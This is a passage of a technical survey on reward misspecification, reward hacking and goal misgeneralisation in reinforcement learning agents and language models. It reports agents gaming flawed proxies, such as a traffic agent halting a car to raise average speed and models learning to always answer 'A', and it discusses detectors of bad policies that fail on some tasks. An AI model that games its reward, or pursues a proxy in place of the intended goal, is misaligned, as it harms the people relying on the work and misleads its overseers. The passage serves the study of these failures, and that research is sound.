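In Pannacci and colleagues' experiments, the simulator calculates the reward from the true labels. Outside a simulator, a person would have to watch each run and judge whether the robot had satisfied the formula. Judging a whole run is easier than labelling every image, but an observer who misses a crushed plant will teach the network that the image shows no plant.

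Outcomes can also fail to determine what a symbol means. If every plant in training stands on a green mat, the rewards are the same whether "plant" means the plant or the mat. Adding formulas would not help, because they would all use the same symbol. The designer would need runs with a mat without a plant or a plant without a mat.

A vision-language model could reduce the work further by drafting the machine from a sentence and judging which symbols apply to an image. It would already have learned roughly what plants look like, so it should confuse them with mats less often. But it would still be a noisy labelling function, and it would probably repeat the same mistake whenever the robot returned to the same view. Repeated mistakes of this kind misled the mining robot.

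### What a designer can check

The main advantage of a symbolic objective is that people can inspect it. From the coffee machine's table, a designer can see that the robot must fetch coffee before entering the office, and that the penalty for stepping on a plant applies at every stage. The designer can also check that the reward arrives at the right moment in invented histories, such as "office, coffee, office". None of this requires training a robot. A missing condition is much harder to find in a list of numbers for 108 cells, or in a neural network that outputs a reward.

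Symbols also make failures easier to locate. If the robot crushes a plant, the designer can check whether the detector reported one. If it did, the fault lies in the machine or the policy. If not, the detector needs work, and the designer can measure its accuracy separately, as in the 2026 paper. This separation is weaker when the network learns its symbols from rewards, because "plant" is then only the name of an output until somebody checks what triggers it.

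The harder decisions are in defining the propositions. "Never step on the plants" has an exact meaning in LTL once "plant" is true or false at every step, but the formula doesn't specify whether a fallen leaf counts, or a trailing stem, or a pot that the robot pushes over without touching the plant. The designer has to decide these cases when building the detector or choosing its training examples, and would face the same questions when writing a numerical reward. As with reward features, the vase in the corridor is unprotected unless somebody defines a proposition for it.

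Symbolic descriptions are most useful when an objective depends on order or memory and its events are easy to detect, as when a warehouse robot must scan one barcode before another. They help much less with an instruction such as "tidy the room without disturbing anything important", because its logical structure is simple and nearly all the difficulty lies in detecting what is important.

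## What goes wrong when a reward cannot see something that matters?

A vase can be missing from the robot's view of the world or from its reward, and the two omissions have different effects. This follows from the definitions, not from a published theorem, and the corridor example is enough to check it.

In the earlier undiscounted corridor, reaching row 10 earns 10, and the intended objective deducts 5 for breaking the vase in the middle cell of row 5. Suppose the two outer cells of row 5 are carpeted, and crossing carpet carries an energy penalty of 0.01. The table shows the average value under the intended objective across the three starting columns. The robot that sees only its row moves straight ahead the whole way.

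| What the robot sees | Reward includes the vase | Reward omits the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Its row | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Its exact cell | 9.99 | 5 |

A robot with a complete reward but a coarse view does worse than it could, because it can't tell when the vase is ahead. When the reward is coarse instead and the view is fine, the robot can exploit every difference that the reward leaves out. Crossing row 5 through the middle cell now earns the most specified reward, so the robot steers into that cell from every start and breaks the vase every time. Compared with the robot that sees only rows, it gains less than 0.01 in specified reward and loses 3.33 in intended value.

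Without the carpet, all three routes would earn the same specified reward, and the robot might or might not hit the vase. If breaking the vase gains the robot even a little reward, the optimal policy breaks it.

### Attributes that compete for resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give general conditions under which such omissions are harmful. They describe the world by L numbers called attributes. For a system that recommends videos, these might be advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The human's utility U rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute always frees resources for another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

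The robot receives a proxy utility that rises with each attribute it includes but omits at least one. It then changes the world gradually to maximize the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise an included one, which would increase the proxy.

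For example, suppose the true utility is √s₁ + √s₂, with a budget of s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10 and neither value allowed below zero. A robot that maximizes a proxy counting only s₁ ends up at s₁ = 10 and s₂ = 0, where the true utility is √10, or about 3.16. An even split would give 2√5, or about 4.47.

The starting point determines whether the human ends up worse off. From s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 8, utility rises from 4.24 to 4.47 as the robot approaches the even split, then falls to 3.16. From s₁ = s₂ = 1, where most of the budget is unused, utility rises from 2 to 3.16, so the human benefits even from this crude proxy.

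A further theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss, which is that for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. If this holds, then for any u and any incomplete proxy, full optimisation pushes utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If it doesn't hold, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

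The square-root example can't show unlimited loss, because its utility never falls below zero. Suppose instead that the utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), with the same budget. An even split gives a utility of about −0.01. If s₂ can fall to −5, the robot moves to s₁ = 15 and the utility is about −148. If s₂ can fall to −10, the utility is about −22,000.

This result depends on diminishing returns and a shared budget. If the utility were s₁ + s₂, every full use of the budget would be worth 10, and a proxy that counted only s₁ would do no harm. If each attribute had its own budget of 5, the robot would have no reason to lower s₂. In the corridor, the carpet created a similar trade-off, because keeping the vase whole meant giving up a little reward.

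In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, the true utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, weighted equally, and no attribute can fall below zero, the robot ends with those two at 7.07 and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. In their own experiments, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

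### Limiting the robot or updating its proxy

One remedy is to stop the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out. If the proxy equals the true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values, this restriction makes every gain in the proxy a gain in true utility. Starting from s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 4, for instance, the robot would leave s₂ alone and raise s₁ to 6, increasing utility from 3 to 4.45, close to the maximum. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot must avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

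Alternatively, the human can inspect the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only as much as it must to raise the included ones.

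The human should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource. At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 8, an extra unit adds about 0.35 through s₁ and 0.18 through s₂, so naming s₁ helps. At the even split the sensitivities are equal, and the human must stop the robot. The guarantee also requires smooth functions with a concave utility and a convex constraint. The robot must move slowly relative to the time between inspections and not interfere with the human's ability to correct it.

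Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible state. At each inspection, the human names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. But somebody has to know how sensitive each attribute is, including those that earlier proxies left out. If nobody has thought of an attribute, updating the proxy won't protect it, although asking people the right questions may reveal it.

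### Proxies that never reverse a preference

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems need competition for resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop that assumption and ask when improving a policy by the proxy could ever make it worse by the true reward. Two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

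J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' values under the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Reversed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
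| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom against kitchen |

A small change in the true rewards can therefore determine whether it is safe to leave out a room or round off its importance.

The proxy in the third row is a simplification of the true reward. It gives the same value to some policies that the true reward values differently, such as cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, but it never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. This resembles state abstraction, except that it merges policies instead of states. The proxy in the first row is unhackable but isn't a simplification, because it gives different values to policies that the true reward values equally. It gives cleaning the attic and bedroom a higher value than cleaning the attic and kitchen, while the true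 reward gives both 2.

The safe cases disappear when the robot can randomise its actions. In the first row, always cleaning only the attic has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic with a probability of 90 per cent, has a lower proxy value of 0.9 but a higher true value of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite MDP, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every pair of policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. A policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy collects each one. If neither condition holds, some small change in these frequencies raises one value and lowers the other, and the agent can make that change because stochastic policies vary continuously. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly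 deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem, because those policies can still vary in every direction.

When the set of policies is finite, such as the set of all deterministic policies, a reward can differ from the original and still be unhackable. Gradually adjusting the original until it reverses one of its preferences produces such a reward just before the reversal, when the two policies tie. There may be few such options, though. In an example with two states and four deterministic policies, rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings. For each of these 12, a simplification can make only one pair of policies equal without making all four equal.

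*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects what it calls a minor oversight in this result for finite sets. The result also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. A set of two policies never meets this condition. A reward that neither ties nor reverses the two must rank them as the original does, so no different unhackable reward exists.

It also extends the theory to errors in transition models, such as the abstract MDPs used for planning. A model is exploitable if it reverses the real environment's ranking of two policies. On large policy sets, every model that gives policies different values is exploitable unless it ranks them all correctly. For models, a safe approximation may not exist even when the set of policies is finite. But the paper derives a planning horizon within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

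### More capable agents and lower true reward

A hackable reward allows a harmful improvement, but training may not find it. In an early systematic test, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated environments. Some proxies gave a consideration the wrong weight, while others measured the wrong quantity or measured the right one in too few places. The table shows how the results changed as the agents' neural networks were made larger.

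| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Covid policy | Health cost too small | No | No |
| Covid policy | Political cost missing | Yes | Yes |
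| Atari *Riverraid* | Penalty for jerky movement too small | No | No |
| Atari *Riverraid* | Shooting penalty added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

True reward fell for one of the four proxies that gave a quantity the wrong weight, and for four of the five that left a quantity out, replaced it with another, or measured only part of it. Nine handpicked cases are too few to show that this difference holds in general.

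In one traffic task, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from a slip road onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway moved faster, but the stopped car never reached its destination, so the average commute lengthened.

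Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. In the Covid simulation, more testing gave the agent a clearer view of infections. The proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell slightly, much as a finer view harmed the corridor robot's results. More precise control of acceleration had a similar effect in the traffic simulation. In *Riverraid*, the proxy with too small a movement penalty had looked harmless when only network size varied, but longer training under it eventually lowered the true reward.

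Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced patients' health risk further but used more insulin, and they count as failures because the chosen true reward is the patient's expected cost. In the Covid task, the larger network kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it counts as a failure because it imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

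Sudden changes make monitoring difficult because they are hard to predict from the results of smaller agents. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by guessing. The best detector for each task did this 71 to 89 per cent of the time, but every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

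### Is the standard too strict?

A reversed preference may be too small to matter. Suppose the cleaning robot's true rewards are 1, 1 and 1 and its proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0.99. With stochastic policies this pair is hackable, but preferring the wrong policy loses at most 0.01 of true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

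Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject the standard as unrealistic. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour the designers have in mind. Their definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

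By this definition, the carpeted corridor is a clear case of hacking. If the base policy always goes forward, the correlation between the specified and intended rewards is about 0.96, counting every move equally. But optimising the specified reward lowers the true value from 8.33 to 5. Pan and colleagues also found hacking in several cases where the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation.

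Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to keep the agent close to the base policy by maximising

proxy return − λ √χ²

Here χ² measures how far the agent's visit counts have moved from those of the base policy, and λ is larger when the correlation is weaker. This objective is provably a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Developers of language models commonly use a similar penalty, but theirs compares action probabilities instead of the situations the agent reaches. In traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control and language-model training, penalising changes in visit counts gave better true reward.

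The penalty also preserves the base policy's faults. If a corridor robot's base policy always goes forward, a single sideways move makes χ² infinite. The penalty therefore stops the robot from steering into the vase but also from steering around it, and the robot still breaks the vase in a third of runs.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same weaker definition and proves, under its assumptions, that its repaired proxy is not hackable under that definition. This guarantee rules out doing worse than the reference policy, but it does not rule out every reversal that Skalse and colleagues would count.

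### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Laidlaw and colleagues optimise one proxy and add a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If all rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the reference policy, that policy's improvement in true reward is at least

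r P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy reward minus the reference policy's average. The formula splits the true reward into a part proportional to the proxy, with weight r, and a part uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the uncorrelated part penalises exactly what the new policy does more often than the reference policy does.

Suppose a policy has P = 1 and χ² = 5. With r = 0.9, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.03. With r = 0.3, it allows a loss of up to 1.61. The same apparent improvement on the proxy can therefore be barely safe or quite risky, depending on r, a correlation that the designer usually can't measure. The guarantee also holds only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits.

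Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same four kinds of task and a small tomato-watering game, with five training runs for each. They tried several values of r and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values were 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the other two. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns are to be expected, since the new method maximises worst-case return.

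They also sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The robust policy had higher average returns and less variation over a wide range of levels. Part of the gap came from better estimates of how often each policy visits each situation. The older method also improved when the researchers more thoroughly trained the network that makes these estimates.

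A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when the list of features was correct. Its advantage shrank when the researchers evaluated it with features absent from training, such as political cost in the pandemic task, while the version without a feature list did only slightly worse.

Another option is to stop training early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy and the true reward as vectors and assumes that the designer can put an upper bound on the angle between them. Training stops before any candidate for the true reward within that bound would begin to fall. This deliberately cautious rule can lose true reward, because most of the other candidates would still be rising.

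The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes hacking partly to compressing complex objectives into simple signals. It discusses limits on optimisation, more detailed rewards, and evaluators that developers update as the policy changes. These updates resemble Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's repeated updating of the proxy.

### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

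More detailed rewards may not be enough for a very capable agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment and perfectly optimises a proxy based only on outcomes. They derive a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

information ≥ (1/p) × [ v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

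The safety threshold is v, and q is roughly the true value the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. The probability that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome is p. The bracket reflects the information needed to identify a safe outcome. Most outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the designer must in effect supply about 1/p alternatives.

With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is a lot of information but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, but that figure depends mostly on their assumption that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. In their simplified model, needing one terabyte to identify a safe outcome means that only one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe.

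The theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version relaxes this by sorting outcomes into known groups whose members all have the same reward, a form of state abstraction for outcomes. The multiplier then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would stay large, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But if people's preferences depend on broad groups, and a capable agent can nearly always reach any of them, the multiplier is close to 1.

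They also prove that a proxy containing very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly. Under mild conditions, some proxy and some limit on optimisation together do better than the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. The proof shows that such a limit exists, but not how to find it.

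## Why can an agent learn the wrong goal from a correct reward?

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a reward that leaves nothing out. The corridor robot that always trained with a lamp in row 10 may go to row 6 if the lamp is moved there, even though its reward for reaching row 10 was what the designer intended. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

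This failure differs from reward hacking in how the agent scores. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores highly on that reward, whereas the robot in row 6 earns nothing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can occur together if the designer specifies the goal badly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

### How training settles on one goal

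A reward affects training only in the situations the agent encounters. If two goals earn the same reward in all those situations, nothing in the data favours either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

Which goal the agent learns then depends partly on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and partly on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others (Shah, Varma and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022).

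A small head start can be enough. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model in which training only shifts weight between fixed policies. If two policies tie for the highest reward r*, their weights w₁ and w₂ obey

d/dt log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. The policy that starts ahead keeps pulling further ahead for as long as worse policies remain in the mixture.

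### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

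The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The network may have treated "at the coin" and "at the end of the level" as the same abstract state. This didn't reduce its reward in training, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Training never included states that would show this abstraction to be unsafe, such as the agent standing at the end of a level with the coin far behind it. The abstraction could come from an encoder that discards the coin, or from a policy that receives the coin's position but has never needed it.

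Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. The agent went for the coin much more reliably, and a higher percentage helped further.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agent had merged. The agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated values. Across 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to other places, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although both had trained on the same correct reward for coins.

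The same paper shows that a proxy can also be a colour or a kind of object. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents favour proxies that are simpler to detect than the intended goal, or that come up more often, as keys do.

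### Wrong goal or lost competence?

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it can no longer act competently. To show how this differs from learning the wrong goal, Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from run to run. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

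When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced its partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new partner past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though it could observe its past rewards and so could in principle have noticed the mistake.

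Shah and colleagues classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent's behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal and the agent is still capable of the intended task. They count it as capable if a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. An agent that could not reach a moved coin even after such tuning would have a competence problem.

Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test that compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. The "agent" explanation assumes that the path came from something pursuing one of a list of possible rewards R. The "device" explanation assumes a fixed rule d for choosing moves, with no reward behind it:

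p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The test detects a wrong goal when the policy earns little reward in the new environment but the agent explanation makes the policy's paths more probable on average. The researchers tried this in a small grid world, with one possible reward for each square. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

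| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | Over 99.9% |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | Over 99.9% |
| Gets stuck when its start moves | 72 | 69 | 7% |

The test classified all three correctly, but it requires a list of candidate goals, and the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, the researchers relied on a plausible guess about the goal and on follow-up experiments such as the permeable wall.

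The right remedy depends on whether an agent fails because it lacks competence or because it learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned reward. Improving the model of the world should reduce failures of competence. But if the learned reward is wrong, a better model may make things worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

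### Training on the levels with the most regret

A designer would think to move the coin in 2 per cent of levels only if they already suspected that its position matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that look for informative levels automatically.

In one model of this problem, an environment is a collection of levels with a true goal and a proxy goal, and the designer doesn't need to know the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than a constant C short of the highest value achievable under the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets afterwards.

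In the corridor, a level is non-distinguishing if the lamp is in row 10 and distinguishing if the lamp is elsewhere. Assume that reaching row 10 earns a reward of 1, with no discount. If the lamp is elsewhere in 1 per cent of training levels, a robot that always goes to the lamp earns 0.99 on average. Perfect optimisation would rule this policy out, because always going to row 10 earns 1. But real training is approximate, and it could settle on this policy if it may stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average. The robot would then earn nothing in a building where the lamp is never in row 10.

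Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. If training stops within ε of the best average reward, and α is at most ε, then it may return a policy that is optimal for the proxy and falls short by more than βC in deployment. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how probable it is, which depends on the inductive biases.

Their alternative uses regret, the value lost compared with an optimal policy, measured here for each level. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

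min_π max_θ [ max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ) ]

where θ is a level. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. The lamp-following robot has a regret of 1 wherever the lamp is not in row 10, so the adversary would choose only such levels, however rare they were in the original mix.

A policy that can see which level it is in can be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels.

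A regret-maximising adversary avoids unsolvable levels because they have zero regret. An adversary that only looked for low reward could fill training with such levels, and the agent would learn nothing.

The guarantee requires that the agent can train in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Regret is calculated from the reward, so it won't count a broken vase if the reward doesn't penalize breaking it.

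Experiments in three grid mazes tested these ideas by varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before the agent learned the true goal under ordinary training, which samples levels at a fixed rate.

| True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the corner where it usually is | 10% |
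| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish it usually sits on | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

With CoinRun's 2 per cent, these results suggest that no single share is safe for every task.

Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when only 1 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination was exact regret values with ACCEL, a method that stores high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them. Agents trained this way pursued the true goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

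Those exact values came from a program that solved each maze, and designers won't have such a program for most real tasks. The more realistic version estimated the best possible return in a level from the highest return the agent had earned there. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests. An agent rarely does well by chance in a level with few chests, so its best past return there is low and its estimated regret is small.

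The theory also assumes an adversary that can find the worst level, but current methods mostly have to encounter it first. When training contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

None of these theorems shows which goal an agent will learn when several are consistent with its training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict this from the agent's training history.

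The agents learned to find an object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. The reward was correct but didn't determine whether the agent should seek red things, crosses or only red crosses. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, and twelve agents trained on one object each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distracting object.

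Each agent then entered mazes with two objects, and the researchers recorded which one it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been training goals, and ran each pair 100 times.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in the training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted to three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining quarter, excluding near-ties, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often than the other in 89.73 per cent of cases.

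Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, the opposite of what happened with Langosco and colleagues' yellow line. But the preference depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the second goal's new feature less.

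Brown and Young's model reproduces these effects with simple arithmetic. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object g raises its value v_g to a fixed target, and each feature i changes by

(target − v_g) × K(i, g)/K(g, g)

K is a table of similarities between features, fitted to the agents' choices. K(i, g) is the sum of the entries for i and each feature of g, and K(g, g) is the sum of the entries for every pairing of g's own features. The next table applies this rule to the published similarities, with a target of 1 and all values starting at zero.

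| Training goals | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the last row, red already has a high value when the second stage begins. A red cross therefore starts at 0.42, so the agent has less left to learn and "cross" ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.67. "Diamond" keeps nearly all its value, although the second stage never rewarded it.

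With its full settings, the model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.71 per cent of cases when it also predicted how often the agent would reach neither object. The figure was 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young left out runs that reached neither. They calculated both percentages on the data they had used to fit the model, but its error hardly rose when they tested it on other training histories.

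A version that used only the last training stage scored 77.28 per cent on the first measure, so earlier goals matter. A version that used both stages but left out their order scored 87.10 per cent, so order adds little overall. All the agents shared one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and each training history had only one run, so the preference for shapes may not carry over to other networks.

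### Evidence from language models

There seems to be little direct evidence of goal misgeneralisation in language-model agents that act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates it with the coin experiment. Research on goal drift concerns a different process. *Technical Report* (2025) reports that the longer language-model agents had spent on an intermediate goal, the further their stated goals moved from their assigned goal, but this change happened during a run, not in training.

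In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by simply choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

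Many models had learned to choose A. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, chose it 99 per cent of the time and got 26 per cent of the answers right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled options got about 67 per cent right. Size alone doesn't predict which models will fail. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 largely resisted the shortcut, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A 94 per cent of the time.

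Some models could still do the mathematics. A second language model classified 66 per cent of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses as containing reasoning that supported the right answer but selecting a wrong option. A simpler check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, found this mismatch in only 19 per cent. The true rate is uncertain, but in these responses the model seems more likely to have learned a wrong rule for choosing an answer than to have lost the ability to find the right one.

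Another 200 training steps with shuffled options repaired some models, but the repair was less complete on subjects not used in retraining. In two of three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84 per cent of 50 general-knowledge questions. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that checking a repair only on the kind of task used for retraining can miss remaining bias.

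### Does the agent really have a goal?

"Choose A" sounds more like a habit than a goal, and the CoinRun agent's behavior can be described the same way. Perhaps the agent just moves right and jumps in response to what it sees, without wanting to reach the end.

Results from the game CoinRun give this objection some support. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game, compares a trained agent with a policy that picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and the random policy in 55.50 per cent. This small difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. Descriptions of the agent's supposed goal also differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as reaching the coin's original location, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as reaching the end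 of the level, but "move right" is a better description of an agent that continues through a permeable wall.

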